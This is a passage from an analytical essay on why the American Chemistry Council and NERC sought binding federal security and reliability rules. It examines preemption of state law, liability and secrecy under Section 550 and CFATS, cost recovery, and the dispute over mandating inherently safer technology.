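The first threat of stricter rules after September 11 came from Congress. Barely a month after the attacks, Senator Jon Corzine of New Jersey introduced the Chemical Security Act of 2001. The bill would have put the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in charge of chemical plant security, and it focused on making plants reduce or replace their hazardous chemicals. In The Federal Lawyer, Conrad complains that it contained nothing about security in the usual sense of detecting, deterring and delaying attackers.

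The industry fought the bill hard. Conrad writes that it was "resolutely opposed" to government requirements for inherently safer technology, and it expected EPA to sympathize with people who wanted to eliminate chemicals such as chlorine. Other members of Congress introduced similar bills over the next few years. The two sides moved somewhat closer after 2003, when the serious proposals gave the main role to DHS instead of EPA, but neither would compromise on inherently safer technology.

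Even if the industry could block these bills for five years, it may have wanted a law because it could not count on blocking them forever. Another attack or a change in the control of Congress could have given supporters of a stricter bill the votes they needed. ACC was in a hurry by the summer of 2006. Durbin told the House Committee on Homeland Security that "time is running out for this Congress to act" and that ACC's biggest concern was the congressional calendar. But a lobbyist would say the same about any bill he supported, since unfinished bills die when a Congress ends.

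Congress passed Section 550 that October. Conrad attributes the deal to lawmakers' fear of being criticized for inaction and to uncertainty about who would control the next Congress. The Democrats won both houses a month later. According to Shea and Tatelman, by late March 2007 the House had two new bills on chemical security, and both chambers had added provisions on it to a spending bill. One of the House bills would have let DHS reject a plant's security plan for lacking a particular measure, which Section 550 forbade. It would also have let people other than the DHS secretary sue to enforce the rules. If the industry had waited for the next Congress, it would have been bargaining with less friendly lawmakers.

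The industry was still worried in 2008. Conrad describes DHS and industry leaders as allies who were "united, to some extent, by fear of what Congress' next bill might look like." Section 550 was due to expire in 2009, and the House Homeland Security Committee had already approved a replacement that could have changed the program in many ways. A competing bill would have done little more than remove the expiry date. Conrad says DHS was working hard to make its program look so well established that Congress would settle for the simpler bill.

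This is good evidence that the industry valued the 2006 law as protection against a stricter one, because Conrad was sympathetic to the industry and had no reason to invent the fear. But it dates from two years after the law passed, and a company can come to value a law for reasons that had little to do with why it asked for one.

### New York's law and New Jersey's order

The states' rules were milder than the debate in Congress might suggest. Balboni's first bill, in 2003, included penalties and sorted plants by risk, and in his words it "went nowhere." He then negotiated with chemical companies. They asked him to leave out penalties and to let them keep their security plans at the plants, because they feared that plans in a government office would be open to freedom of information requests. He agreed to both, and the governor signed the law in July 2004.

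Balboni called the result "a voluntary compliance measure." State officials picked out 144 high-risk facilities, reviewed their security and suggested improvements, but could not punish a company that ignored them. By mid-2006 they had visited all 22 plants in the highest-risk tier.

New Jersey went further on November 21, 2005, when Acting Governor Richard Codey made a set of best practices mandatory for 140 facilities by order. A state task force that included industry representatives had approved the practices in 2003, basing them on ACC's Security Code and on guidelines from the American Petroleum Institute. Each facility had 120 days to assess its vulnerabilities, including its access controls, background checks and computer security. Another witness at the House Committee on Homeland Security hearing, the security consultant David Moore, described the order as the first state requirement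 for chemical plants to protect themselves against terrorism.

For most of these facilities, New Jersey had turned the industry's own guidance into law. The order also required 43 of the facilities, which already came under a state program on toxic accidents, to review whether they could adopt inherently safer technology and report what they found. They did not have to adopt it, and Conrad notes that a company could explain why it was not feasible. He argues that in every other respect the order was less demanding than the federal rules DHS later issued.

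If Conrad is right, a federal law offered ACC's members little relief from existing state rules. In New York, they exchanged a law without penalties for a federal one with fines and the threat of closure. In New Jersey, they stood to be freed from only one duty, which was to write a report. A company that wanted only to escape the state rules would have been better off without Section 550.

The states might have gone further, though. Rick Engler, director of an alliance called the New Jersey Work Environment Council, told NPR's Pam Fessler in April 2007 that the state was preparing more ambitious rules on safer chemicals and processes. In the same report, Ted Cromwell, ACC's director of security and operations, said that companies spending large sums on security wanted to know they would not "get blindsided with new or additional requirements." Cromwell did not mention New Jersey in that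 remark, but a federal ceiling would remove the risk he described.

### The fight over preemption, 2006 to 2007

The bill before the House committee in June 2006 would have stopped states from issuing laws that "frustrate" the federal law. Representative Loretta Sanchez, who had helped write the bill, said states could still go beyond the federal rules, but Pallone thought "frustrate" was too unclear to protect the states.

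ACC wanted stronger language. In his written testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security, Durbin asked Congress to borrow a test from the Hazardous Materials Transportation Act, which preempts state requirements unless they are "substantively the same as" the federal ones. Under that test, states could have copied the federal program but not imposed stricter requirements.

Durbin argued that chemical security, like nuclear or aviation security, was a national concern, and that a patchwork of state rules might make plants less safe by misdirecting resources. The nuclear comparison is the closer one, since nuclear and chemical plants both stay in one place. Uniform rules have a more obvious value for airliners and trucks carrying chlorine, which can cross several states in a day. Phillip Crowley of the Center for American Progress, a liberal research group, told the same hearing that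 Congress should set strong minimum standards without necessarily preventing states from going further.

Congress did not address preemption in Section 550, which left DHS to decide how broadly to claim it. Shea and Tatelman report that DHS's draft rule of December 28, 2006, proposed to preempt any state or local rule that "conflicts with, hinders, poses an obstacle to or frustrates the purposes of" the federal ones. Conrad calls the draft "aggressive" and reads it as implying that federal law occupied the whole field.

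DHS based its claim on the clause in Section 550 that barred it from requiring any particular security measure. It reasoned that Congress had balanced security against a plant's freedom to choose its methods, and that a state would upset this balance by requiring a particular measure.

This argument depends on what counts as a conflict. In the narrow sense, two laws conflict when nobody can obey both. A federal rule that lets a plant choose between guards and cameras does not conflict in this sense with a state rule that requires guards, because the plant can obey both by hiring guards. But courts also find a conflict when a state law is an obstacle to what Congress was trying to achieve. If Congress wanted plants to have a choice, a state law that removes it may be such an obstacle. On this reasoning, a mild federal performance standard can displace stricter state rules even though it doesn't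 ban them. Shea and Tatelman thought the draft would likely have preempted prescriptive state rules such as New Jersey's.

The draft drew what Conrad calls "fierce criticism," and DHS retreated. When it issued the rules in April 2007, it said they preempted only state programs that conflicted with the federal one. Homeland Security Secretary Michael Chertoff told NPR that New Jersey's existing program did not conflict. Senator Frank Lautenberg of New Jersey was not reassured, and Fessler reported that he promised to push for legislation to protect state programs.

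He succeeded that December, when President Bush signed a large spending law providing that Section 550 and the DHS rules would preempt state chemical security requirements only if there was an "actual conflict." The provision made clear that Congress had not meant to bar states from regulating chemical security altogether. It may not have ended the argument, because courts have used "actual conflict" to cover state laws that obstruct the purposes of federal law as well as those that make it impossible to comply with both. The national associations of governors and state legislatures had supported the provision, and ACC "strongly opposed" it, according to a January 2008 report in Claims Journal, an insurance trade publication.

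### How much this explains about ACC

ACC almost certainly wanted a federal ceiling, since it asked for one in 2006 and fought the law that ruled one out in 2007. It is less clear whether ACC asked for a mandate in order to get that ceiling.

The timing suggests that the industry was not simply reacting to state laws. Durbin asked the Senate for federal rules in July 2005, four months before New Jersey's order. Only three states had adopted programs by 2008, when Conrad was writing, compared with the two dozen that had passed right-to-know laws. Conrad thinks preemption became so contentious mainly because supporters of inherently safer technology used it as another way to promote their cause. But ACC was already complaining about a patchwork in 2005, and New Jersey's best practices dated from 2003, so ACC may have been trying to secure federal rules before many states acted.

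ACC also said it had not opposed all state regulation, and Durbin told the House hearing that it had supported the New York and Maryland laws as "responsible approaches." But New York's law had no penalties because the industry had asked for none, so ACC's members risked little by supporting it. ACC's support for that law is therefore weak evidence against the idea that it was trying to escape state law.

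ACC supported a lenient New York law that added to the patchwork of state rules, and it opposed the provision that kept New Jersey free to be stricter. If its main concern had been that rules differed from state to state, New York's law should have troubled it about as much as New Jersey's order did. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Cooperative Federalism and Climate Change* argues that opponents of state regulation almost always raise the patchwork argument against rules that are tougher than federal law. The Center favors strong regulation and was writing about climate policy, but ACC's record looks similar.

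The oil refiners' association told the House committee that any chemical security law should preempt state and local rules, citing the confusing demands that different governments had made after the recent Gulf Coast hurricanes. Many refineries and chemical plants faced similar state politics, and New Jersey had both. Yet the refiners did not ask for a federal law, so their wish for preemption if one passed evidently did not mean they wanted the law itself.

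ACC still supported the mandate after failing to get the ceiling on state law. It welcomed the rules of April 2007, although DHS had by then dropped its broad claim to override state law. Cromwell told NPR that the country would be safer and that all other high-risk chemical facilities would now have to meet the same standards as ACC's members. ACC therefore wanted relief from state law but did not make its support depend on it. Fear of a stricter federal bill is the more convincing half of this explanation, because that threat had existed since October 2001 and Section 550 reduced it even without addressing state law.

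### Why the motive was different in electricity

NERC's bill posed little threat to the states. Cook told senators in 2001 that the new organization would set rules only for the high-voltage system. States would keep full control over local distribution lines, where about 80 percent of power outages happen, and over questions about the safety of electric service and whether they had enough power plants. On reliability, the bill had the same limited preemption that Congress later put into Section 215.

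NERC had worked out these terms with representatives of the states, and the coalition behind the bill included the national associations of state utility commissioners, energy officials and consumer advocates. The chemical industry's lobbyists had no such support, and the associations of governors and state legislatures opposed their position on preemption. Cook gave senators seven reasons why the voluntary system would no longer work, and none of them was conflicting state laws.

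The difference arose because a state can regulate its own chemical plants without its neighbors' help but cannot run its part of a shared power grid alone. State rules were therefore a poor substitute for NERC's, and the electric industry had less to fear from them.

Federal legislation had mattered much more to the industry in the 1960s, when the utilities created NERC in response to a bill in Congress. Richard Drouin, who later chaired NERC's board, recalled that the industry thought acting first would preempt government action. By "preempt" he meant getting in ahead of the government, not legally displacing state law.

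In 1968, though, the utilities used a voluntary code to head off a mandate. ACC may have done the same with its Security Code, which its board adopted eight months after Corzine introduced his bill. In both industries, fear of Congress may explain the voluntary code at least as well as it explains the later request to replace it with binding rules.

By 2001 the utilities faced no comparable bill. The Senate had passed NERC's proposal in 2000, but the House did not. The four bills that Cook described as pending a year later all contained NERC's language or something similar. He warned against simply giving the job to FERC, which lacked the technical staff, but none of those bills would have done so.

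## The case that binding rules gave legal and financial cover

A company that pays for security under a voluntary code takes two risks that a mandate might reduce. After an attack, victims may sue and argue that it should have done more. If a government regulates its prices, the regulator may not let it charge customers for spending that no law required. A mandate could therefore appeal even to a company with no free-riding competitors and no hostile state legislature. There is little evidence that chemical companies asked for regulation to protect themselves from lawsuits. The evidence is better for electric utilities, but most of it is about recovering costs.

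### Four protections and what the chemical industry asked for

Liability cover can mean several things, which have very different value to a company:

- **Immunity from damages** stops victims from recovering money from the company, or caps what they can recover.
- **A compliance defense** lets the company escape liability by proving that it followed the rule.
- **A bar on private enforcement suits** means that only the government can take the company to court for breaking the rule. Victims can still sue over their injuries under ordinary law.
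- **Secrecy for security plans** keeps the plans away from the public and may make them harder for a victim's lawyers to get.

Immunity or a compliance defense could leave a company better off than it was under a voluntary code. Secrecy and a bar on enforcement suits mostly limit trouble that the mandate itself creates. Without a mandate, there is no federal rule to sue over and no security plan in a federal file, so a company that cared only about these two protections would do better with no mandate.

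| Protection | What ACC asked for in 2005 | What Section 550 and CFATS gave |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity from damages | Nothing | Nothing |
| Compliance defense | Nothing | Nothing |
| Bar on private enforcement suits | Nothing, though ACC defended the bar in 2009 | Only DHS may sue a plant to enforce the rules |
| Secrecy for security plans | Protection from public release | Protection from public release, including under state and local law |

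In *Testimony of Martin J. Durbin* (2005), ACC did not ask for a limit on damages. Its June 2006 statement to Congress did not mention liability either. At the 2006 hearing, Phillip Crowley, a supporter of strict regulation, suggested capping liability to reward facilities that went beyond physical security and adopted safer alternatives.

ACC may have raised damages in private. But it openly asked for secrecy and for preemption of state law, both of which were controversial, so embarrassment alone is a weak explanation for its public silence on the subject.

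### How a court would treat compliance

An injured neighbor who sues for negligence has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Complying with a safety statute is evidence of reasonable care, but usually not a full defense. Courts generally treat such statutes as minimum standards, so a jury may still find that a reasonable company would have done more.

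Breaking a statute has a stronger effect. In most states, an unexcused violation establishes that the company was careless if lawmakers meant the statute to protect people like the victim from that kind of harm. Lawyers call this negligence per se. Some states treat the violation only as evidence of carelessness. Either way, the victim must still prove that the violation caused the injury.

Suppose attackers drive a truck through the gate of a plant that stores chlorine and blow open a tank, and the gas injures several hundred neighbors. The company had a fence, cameras and a guard at the gate, as its DHS-approved security plan required. The neighbors sue, arguing that concrete barriers would have stopped the truck. DHS's approval will probably help the company with the jury, but the jury may still decide that a careful company with that much chlorine near people's homes would have installed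 barriers.

The company's case looks weaker if it had left the guard post empty for a month. The neighbors could then argue that the company had broken a federally approved plan, and they might not need to persuade the jury that guards were a sensible precaution. They would still have to show that a guard could have stopped the truck or raised the alarm in time.

Some invented numbers show how a mandate could help one company and hurt another. Suppose the neighbors' losses come to $200 million and, with no federal rule, they have a 30 percent chance of winning. The company's expected cost after an attack is $60 million. If a federal rule lowers the neighbors' chance to 20 percent when the plant was in compliance and raises it to 60 percent when it was not, the expected cost becomes $40 million for a compliant plant and $120 million for one in breach. A company gains from the rule if its chance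 of being in breach when attacked is below 25 percent, and loses if the chance is higher.

A voluntary code carries some of the same legal risk as a binding rule, because a victim can offer an industry's own code as evidence of what careful companies do. An ACC member that had ignored the Security Code could expect a plaintiff to raise that in court. But breaking a trade association's code is not negligence per se, so breaking a mandate carries more risk.

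CFATS reduced this risk by using broad performance standards. It is hard to prove that a plant violated a requirement to deter and delay intruders, and a court may hesitate to base negligence per se on such a general requirement. The plan that a plant submits to DHS is more specific, so a victim would find it easier to prove that the plant violated it.

Other parts of the program could hurt a company in court. A company sued after an attack would probably argue that the terrorists caused the injuries, and courts often respond by asking whether the crime was foreseeable. The company's argument is harder to make if DHS has placed the plant in its highest risk tier. DHS must also give a noncompliant plant a written explanation, which creates a record that the company knew about a weakness. If an attack came before the company had fixed it, that record could be very damaging evidence.

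### Preemption as a possible shield

A company might have argued that federal law displaced the negligence claim. In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Company* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled against a driver who had sued over a missing airbag. Federal regulators had deliberately given carmakers a choice of restraint systems, and a state court verdict requiring airbags would have interfered with that choice.

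DHS used similar reasoning to claim broad preemption in its draft rule of December 2006. If that claim had stood, the chlorine plant could have argued that a jury had no authority to require concrete barriers. The December 2007 amendment to the *Authorizing Statute for the Chemical Facility Anti-terrorism Standards Regulations* made this argument harder by limiting preemption to actual conflicts.

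ACC fought that amendment, so its campaign for preemption could have been partly about lawsuits. This is a guess, though, and Durbin's public arguments for preemption were about state regulation, not lawsuits.

### The SAFETY Act offered cover without a mandate

Congress had already created a way to limit liability for terrorist attacks. The Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act, or SAFETY Act, was part of the Homeland Security Act of 2002. It covers products and services that help prevent, detect or respond to terrorism. Sellers apply to DHS for approval, and a company can also apply for security measures it deploys itself.

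DHS can give sellers two levels of protection. For a "designated" technology, the seller's liability is capped at the amount of insurance DHS requires it to carry. Claims must go to federal court, and victims cannot recover punitive damages. The seller of a "certified" technology also gets a presumption that the court should dismiss the claim, which victims can overcome only by showing fraud or willful misconduct in the application to DHS. Both levels apply only if the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that the attack was an act of terrorism.

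DHS's rules let victims sue only the seller over an approved technology, which also protects the seller's customers. If the chlorine plant had bought an approved vehicle barrier and the barrier had failed, the neighbors could not have sued the plant over that failure. They could still have sued over the empty guard post, unless DHS had also approved the plant's guarding arrangements.

Chemical companies could use the SAFETY Act without a mandate, and it was available almost three years before Durbin asked the Senate for regulation. Each applicant had to persuade DHS, and the protection covered only what DHS had approved, so the Act was not a complete substitute for immunity. Still, for a company worried mainly about lawsuits, it was a more direct remedy than lobbying for rules that would bring federal inspectors into its plants.

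### The bar on private enforcement suits

Only the DHS secretary can sue to enforce Section 550. A neighbor cannot sue to make a plant follow its security plan, but can sue for negligence after being hurt.

The idea was already in a Senate bill, S. 2145, which the homeland security committee approved in June 2006. According to a Congressional Research Service comparison of Senate bills, S. 2145 expressly barred private suits to enforce the law against owners. The committee also amended the bill so that only the affected owner could challenge a DHS decision about a particular plant in court, which would have prevented neighbors from suing DHS for approving a weak plan.

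A rival bill from Senator Lautenberg would have left plants more exposed to lawsuits. It did not limit who could challenge DHS's decisions, so general administrative law would have applied. It also created a duty to use inherently safer technology "to the maximum extent practicable." After an accident or an attack, a victim could have cited that duty and argued that a safer chemical was available. So a company worried about lawsuits had good reason to prefer S. 2145 or Section 550. This helps explain which mandate the industry wanted, but it doesn't explain why the industry wanted a mandate at all.

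ACC made its clearest statement on private suits in June 2009, almost three years after Section 550 passed, when the House was considering a replacement that would have let private citizens sue. In *Statement of Marty Durbin*, Durbin (2009) called this provision "counterproductive." He pointed out that environmental laws often set specific limits on emissions, whereas CFATS used performance standards. He argued that a citizen or a judge would have trouble telling whether a plant had met those standards. He also warned that lawsuits would damage cooperation between DHS and the industry. If Congress doubted that DHS could run the program, he said, it should give the department more staff and resources.

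Durbin had a point about performance standards, because an outsider can measure a chimney's pollution more easily than the adequacy of a plant's defenses. But the secrecy ACC had requested caused part of the difficulty, since a neighbor who cannot see a security plan has little chance of showing that the plant broke it. Durbin's testimony shows that ACC wanted to keep a protection it already had, but it is weak evidence that ACC had sought a mandate to get that protection.

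### Secrecy for security plans

Secrecy is the only legal protection ACC clearly requested from the start. Durbin told senators in 2005 that information about a plant's weaknesses was "literally a roadmap for terrorists." He said a law that made companies produce this information and then allowed its release would be "worse than the status quo."

That remark suggests that secrecy was a condition of ACC's support for a mandate, not a reason for it. Under the voluntary code, a company could keep its vulnerability assessment in its own files, where freedom of information laws did not apply. Once it had to send the assessment to DHS, the company needed a legal exemption to keep it private.

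Congress was receptive. *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Act of 2006* (2006), the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' report on S. 2145, explains that the bill exempted protected information from the federal Freedom of Information Act and from state and local disclosure laws. As introduced, the bill would have required DHS to publish its compliance certificates and its orders against noncompliant plants unless publication would increase the security risk. The committee amended the bill to keep these records secret unless DHS found no added risk, and even then DHS could decline to publish them.

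An attacker would have learned less from these records than from a full security plan, though an order naming a noncompliant plant could have revealed an easy target. Secrecy also spared companies embarrassment and made it harder for the public to judge whether the companies or DHS were doing their jobs.

Section 550 protected information that companies developed under it and overrode state and local disclosure laws. In proceedings to enforce the section, officials had to treat security plans as if they were classified. The section did not spell out how courts should handle the plans in other cases, such as a neighbor's negligence suit. Secrecy could still have made it harder for a victim to prove what the company had promised to do, though it might also have made it harder for a company that had followed its plan to prove its compliance.

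DHS then created a category called chemical-terrorism vulnerability information, whose effects Conrad describes in The Federal Lawyer. Anyone entitled to see the information had to complete DHS training and sign a nondisclosure agreement. DHS also told companies to log who had seen which documents and when, and to seek its approval before giving the information to state or local officials. Companies were unsure how to treat older documents that now fell under the rules, or how to edit protected material to share with their own employees. The secrecy ACC had wanted thus became another compliance burden, and the rules were in some respects stricter than the Coast Guard's for ports.

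### Antitrust protection in the reliability bills

Antitrust law was the electric industry's main legal worry to appear in draft legislation. NERC brought competing companies together to write common rules, and under a mandate it would also punish violators. A generator that couldn't afford the required equipment might claim that its larger rivals had designed the rule to keep it out of the market.

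The U.S. Senate's *Comprehensive Electricity Competition Act* (1998) gave the new reliability organization substantial protection by creating a presumption that it complied with the antitrust laws when it did its job under the act. Members got the same presumption if they acted in good faith under the organization's rules. The presumption was rebuttable, so someone suing could still win by producing enough evidence against it.

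The bill also created a presumption that good-faith steps to comply with a standard were "just and reasonable" and not unduly discriminatory under the Federal Power Act. If a grid operator cut off a competitor's power sale to relieve an overloaded line, and the competitor complained of discrimination, the operator could cite the reliability standard and start with the presumption in its favor. This came close to a compliance defense, though only against claims under that act.

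A year later, the U.S. Senate's *Comprehensive Electricity Competition Act* (1999) offered much less protection. It replaced both presumptions with a rule that courts could not treat writing or carrying out a FERC-approved standard as illegal "per se." Courts condemn agreements that are illegal per se, such as price-fixing between competitors, without asking whether they did any good. Under the 1999 bill, a court would have had to weigh a reliability standard's reasonableness and its effects on competition, so the organization and its members could still have lost.

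Section 215 omits the antitrust clause and contains neither a presumption nor a guarantee that courts will use the reasonableness test. It keeps the 1999 bill's instruction that FERC should not defer to the reliability organization about a standard's effect on competition. FERC's review may give companies some practical protection, because a standard that has passed it should be harder to portray as a conspiracy, but Congress did not write that protection into the section as an antitrust defense.

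The 1998 and 1999 bills are also poor evidence of what utilities wanted. Senators introduced both "by request," on behalf of the Clinton administration, so the antitrust clauses may have reflected the administration's view of what a workable system needed. Antitrust risk is one reason to prefer a statute to NERC's contract plan, since competitors that fine one another under private agreements face more of it than an organization acting under federal oversight. But the seven reasons Cook gave in 2001 for replacing the voluntary system were about compliance and competition, and NERC kept supporting legislation even as the antitrust protection shrank.

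### Passing the cost on to customers

A utility with regulated rates can generally charge customers for prudent costs, plus a return on its investment. When it asks to raise rates, the regulator and consumer groups can challenge individual costs. If the utility spent $10 million on a backup control center that no law required, they can ask why it needed one. If a federal standard requires the center, the dispute is mostly about whether it should have cost $8 million instead. Shareholders might have to absorb all $10 million under a voluntary code, but under a mandate they are more likely to lose only the $2 million that the regulator considers wasteful.

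In section 1241 of the 2005 energy act, Congress required FERC to issue a rule on transmission rates within a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy Policy Act of 2005, P.L. 109-58*. The rule had to let companies recover all prudently incurred costs necessary to comply with mandatory reliability standards. The provision did not cover costs that a company took on voluntarily, so the mandate had a clear financial value for owners of transmission lines.

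Section 1241 did not guarantee that every company would recover its costs. It applied to the transmission rates that FERC regulates, so it did not lift state caps and freezes on retail rates. An independent power producer selling at market prices had no regulated rate to raise and could pass on its costs only if the market price rose.

NERC had sometimes run short of money, so it had its own financial interest in binding rules. The 1999 bill would have spread the reasonable costs of the new reliability organization across all electricity users, and Section 215 likewise required the organization to allocate its charges fairly among end users. NERC would no longer have to depend on utilities being willing to fund it.

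Cook's 2001 complaint about cost recovery, made before the law passed, is evidence of this motive. The motive overlaps with the free-riding explanation.

Chemical companies had no comparable way to recover their costs, because they sold at market prices and a federal rule did not entitle them to charge more. Durbin said in 2009 that DHS expected the program to cost another $8 billion over its first eight years. That would average about $1.1 million for each of the roughly 7,000 plants that DHS then considered high-risk.

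A mandate can also bring public money. Conrad writes that drinking water plants sought regulation by the Environmental Protection Agency after September 11 because it came with funds to carry out the requirements. Section 550 offered chemical companies no such funds.

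## The case that industry wanted to write the rules

A company that expects regulation has good reason to care who writes it. Critics of the chemical industry said it had accepted a mandate only on the condition that it could shape the rules, and critics of NERC have said much the same about the electric industry. Both industries replied that nobody else knew enough to write workable rules. The critics and the industries could both be right, because most of the people who understand chemical reactors or transmission systems work for the companies that own them.

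ACC was content for DHS to write the rules and lobbied over what DHS could put in them, while NERC wanted to write the rules itself.

### ACC's requests and what it got

In 2006 the homeland security committees of the House and the Senate each approved a chemical security bill. Even environmental advocates thought the bills "surprisingly strong," according to CBS News' *Activists Fight Chemical Lobby On Security*. Congress passed neither and instead put Section 550 into a spending bill. Supporters of tougher rules blamed industry lobbyists for bypassing the committees. Jon Corzine, the New Jersey governor who had introduced the first chemical security bill as a senator, complained to lawmakers that the new text "bears no resemblance to either bill reported by the authorizing committees."

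By then ACC had said publicly what it wanted, in Durbin's Senate testimony of July 2005 and again at the House Committee on Homeland Security hearing in June 2006. The table compares ACC's positions with the law and with the DHS rules as The Federal Lawyer described them in 2008.

| What ACC asked for | What Section 550 and CFATS provided |
|---|---|
| Requirements that vary with a plant's risk | Four tiers, with tougher standards for riskier plants |
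| Performance standards | 19 broad standards |
| No mandate for specific security measures | DHS could not reject a plan because a particular measure was present or absent |
| Credit for work already done under ACC's code | DHS could accept private programs, but plants in the top three tiers had to use its own assessment tool |
| DHS power to inspect plants and enforce the rules | Inspections, fines and closure orders |
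| No second layer of rules for ports | An exemption for plants under the Coast Guard |
| Protection of the entire chemical sector | Coverage of high-risk plants in and outside ACC, but not water or wastewater plants |
| A federal ceiling on state rules | No ceiling, after the amendment of December 2007 |

ACC got most of what it wanted, but much of what it wanted was uncontroversial. Robert Stephan of DHS and the Republican chairman of the House subcommittee, whose bill had Democratic co-sponsors, had also called for performance standards based on risk. New York had already sorted its plants into four tiers by the number of people an attack could harm. The similarity between ACC's four tiers and DHS's is therefore weak evidence that ACC designed the federal program.

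The clause on particular measures is better evidence, because legislators had been fighting over that question for five years. Even so, the House bill already contained a similar provision when its sponsors introduced it in June 2006, and Durbin called it "very helpful" the next day. Corzine was right that Section 550 had skipped the usual hearings, but this part of it had been public for three months and did not originate in a last-minute deal.

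DHS then read the clause in a way that helped the industry further. Conrad reports that DHS thought it could not set a performance standard so demanding that only one measure would meet it, since that would amount to requiring that measure. For example, if DHS had required that a successful attack harm nobody outside the fence, a plant with a large tank of chlorine might have had to get rid of the chlorine.

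ACC had less success in getting credit for its members' past work. Its members had assessed all their plants by 2005, but CFATS let companies choose among several approved assessment methods only for plants in the lowest tier. They had to reassess plants in higher tiers with the DHS tool, so they got the least credit for their earlier work at the plants where it mattered most.

DHS also kept considerable discretion. It classified the criteria it used to decide which plants were high-risk, and Conrad expected courts to "defer heavily" to its judgments about security. Companies had to check the backgrounds of employees, contractors and visitors who could enter sensitive areas unescorted. DHS's authority was temporary because the committees that Congress had bypassed insisted on an expiry date in return. Conrad had been ACC's in-house counsel until 2007, but much of his article is about uncertainty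 and burdens under the new program, so it does not read like an account of rules that ACC had written for itself.

### The dispute over inherently safer technology

Above all, ACC wanted to keep the law from giving the government power to judge whether a plant should use inherently safer technology. Conrad's example of the idea is a blimp filled with helium instead of hydrogen. Similarly, a water treatment plant can disinfect with liquid bleach or ultraviolet light instead of chlorine gas. Supporters of a mandate argued that even if guards and fences fail, attackers cannot release a gas that the plant doesn't have.

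Scott Berger, the director of the Center for Chemical Process Safety, gave the engineers' case against a mandate at the June 2006 hearing. He called inherent safety a philosophy of design for which no robust method yet existed. His center had published the standard book on the subject in 1996 as a "concept" book rather than one of its guidelines, because the tools were still primitive. A regulator who orders a plant to use the safer process has to know which process is safer, and engineers often disagree about that.

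Removing one hazard can create another. A plant with a smaller storage tank has less to leak, but it may need more truck deliveries through the surrounding neighborhood. A process that uses a less toxic chemical may run at higher temperatures and pressures, which puts workers at greater risk. Chlorofluorocarbons seemed an excellent choice for refrigerators because they were not flammable and had low toxicity, but scientists later found that they damaged the ozone layer.

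New processes also take time to invent. In written testimony, Berger described a project in which chemists and engineers replaced a large batch reactor with a much smaller one that ran continuously. The research took several years, and the new plant took another year and millions of dollars to build and get working. The design suited only one product. The small reactor was arguably less safe in one respect, because it could be more sensitive to sudden changes such as a feed pump losing power. Berger doubted that the country had enough chemists and engineers to repeat this for thousands of processes.

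He also pointed out that a plant with safer chemistry would still need conventional security against theft, sabotage and contamination, but this is a weak objection to the mandate. Berger said that removing chlorine from a water plant would probably make it safer but would not affect its security, since terrorists might still want to poison the water or shut the plant down. But they could no longer send a cloud of chlorine over a city, which was the kind of attack that had made chemical plants a national issue.

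His objections are strongest against a rule that tells plants which process to use. At the same hearing, Phillip Crowley of the Center for American Progress argued for a milder rule, under which plants would have to evaluate safer alternatives but each operator could choose among them. Representative Frank Pallone's bill would have required plants to examine the options without prescribing any specific change, and New Jersey had already ordered some of its plants to conduct such a review. A regulator can enforce this kind of duty without knowing the best way to make every chemical.

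ACC's members were already doing this evaluation under their Security Code, and GAO found that seven of the ten ACC plants it visited had changed a process as part of their security work. So the evaluation itself cannot have been the main burden. Durbin told senators that ACC was "dubious" of letting government agencies or other outsiders approve or reject these decisions. He wanted to leave the decisions to "process safety professionals."

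To show the industry's expertise, Durbin noted that all nine people who wrote the 1996 book had worked for ACC member companies. This supports the claim, but it also means that the country's leading experts worked for the companies that would have to pay for any change, while much of the danger from leaving a process unchanged fell on the people living nearby.

The industry's one ally with no obvious wish to please it was the Environmental Protection Agency. In 1996 the agency considered requiring plants to analyze alternative technologies under its accident prevention rules, and decided against it. It said that the teams already studying each plant's hazards regularly suggested safer alternatives, and that a formal search would add little. The decision was about accidents and came five years before September 11, but it suggests that one could oppose even the milder kind of mandate without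 being under the industry's influence.

### What 284 facilities did

Crowley's main evidence was a survey his organization carried out with help from two environmental and consumer groups. It covered 1,800 facilities that had stopped filing federal risk management plans. The survey identified 284 facilities in 47 states that had reduced the danger to their neighbors by changing chemicals or processes, or by moving. Crowley said these changes had reduced or removed the threat to at least 38 million people.

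Many of the changes were simple. A wastewater plant in Cincinnati switched from chlorine gas to liquid bleach, which removed a danger to an area with 860,000 residents. A similar switch in Wilmington, Delaware, did the same for 560,000. Among the facilities that gave a cost, 87 percent had spent less than $1 million and about half less than $100,000. About a third expected to save money overall, according to CBS News, partly because they would need less security.

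These figures show that some dangerous facilities could switch cheaply. They probably understate what a general mandate would have cost, because the survey looked for facilities that had already switched, and those with the easiest options had the most reason to switch first. The best opportunities were at water and wastewater plants, which could use common alternatives, while a chemical manufacturer may need the hazardous substance as an ingredient. A GAO official had told the Senate that some changes would require huge capital spending, and that facilities that only used or stored chemicals could generally switch more easily than those that made them.

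The Kuehne Chemical plant in South Kearny, New Jersey, is an extreme example. The company estimated that a catastrophic attack there could cause as many as 12 million casualties. The greatest danger came from the 90-ton rail cars that delivered its chlorine. Kuehne could have made the chlorine on site, but that would have cost more than $100 million, over a hundred times what most facilities in the survey had spent. Kuehne also makes bleach, which water plants buy when they give up chlorine gas. Berger had warned at the hearing that this switch moves part of the risk to another plant, because somebody has to make the bleach from chlorine.

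Crowley also used the survey to argue against leaving the matter to companies. Only about 10 percent of the 284 facilities had been among the most dangerous, those that put at least 100,000 people at risk. At that pace, he said, dealing with the rest would take another 45 years.

Section 550 did little to speed this up. It gave plants some incentive to switch, since reducing their hazards could move them to a lower tier or out of the program, but it exempted the water plants that could switch most easily. In 2008 a House committee approved a bill that would have required high-risk plants to adopt safer technology if it was feasible, significantly reduced the danger, and did not significantly impair their ability to stay in business in the United States. The bill also authorized $225 million over three years to help with the cost. Conrad called its mandate the most nuanced in any federal bill,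 but it would still have let DHS overrule a company's engineers.

This dispute supports the critics' main claim better than anything else in ACC's record. After it lost the fight over state law, ACC continued to support federal rules on how secure its members had to be, but it never accepted federal power over their choice of chemical process.

### NERC's campaign to keep the job

The electric industry had been making the argument from expertise since the 1960s. When Congress considered giving federal regulators a larger role after the 1965 blackout, utilities said that the industry could supply more informed opinions and act as its own critic. This history comes from *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era* (2024), by the law professors Macey, Welton and Wiseman, who think NERC has too much power.

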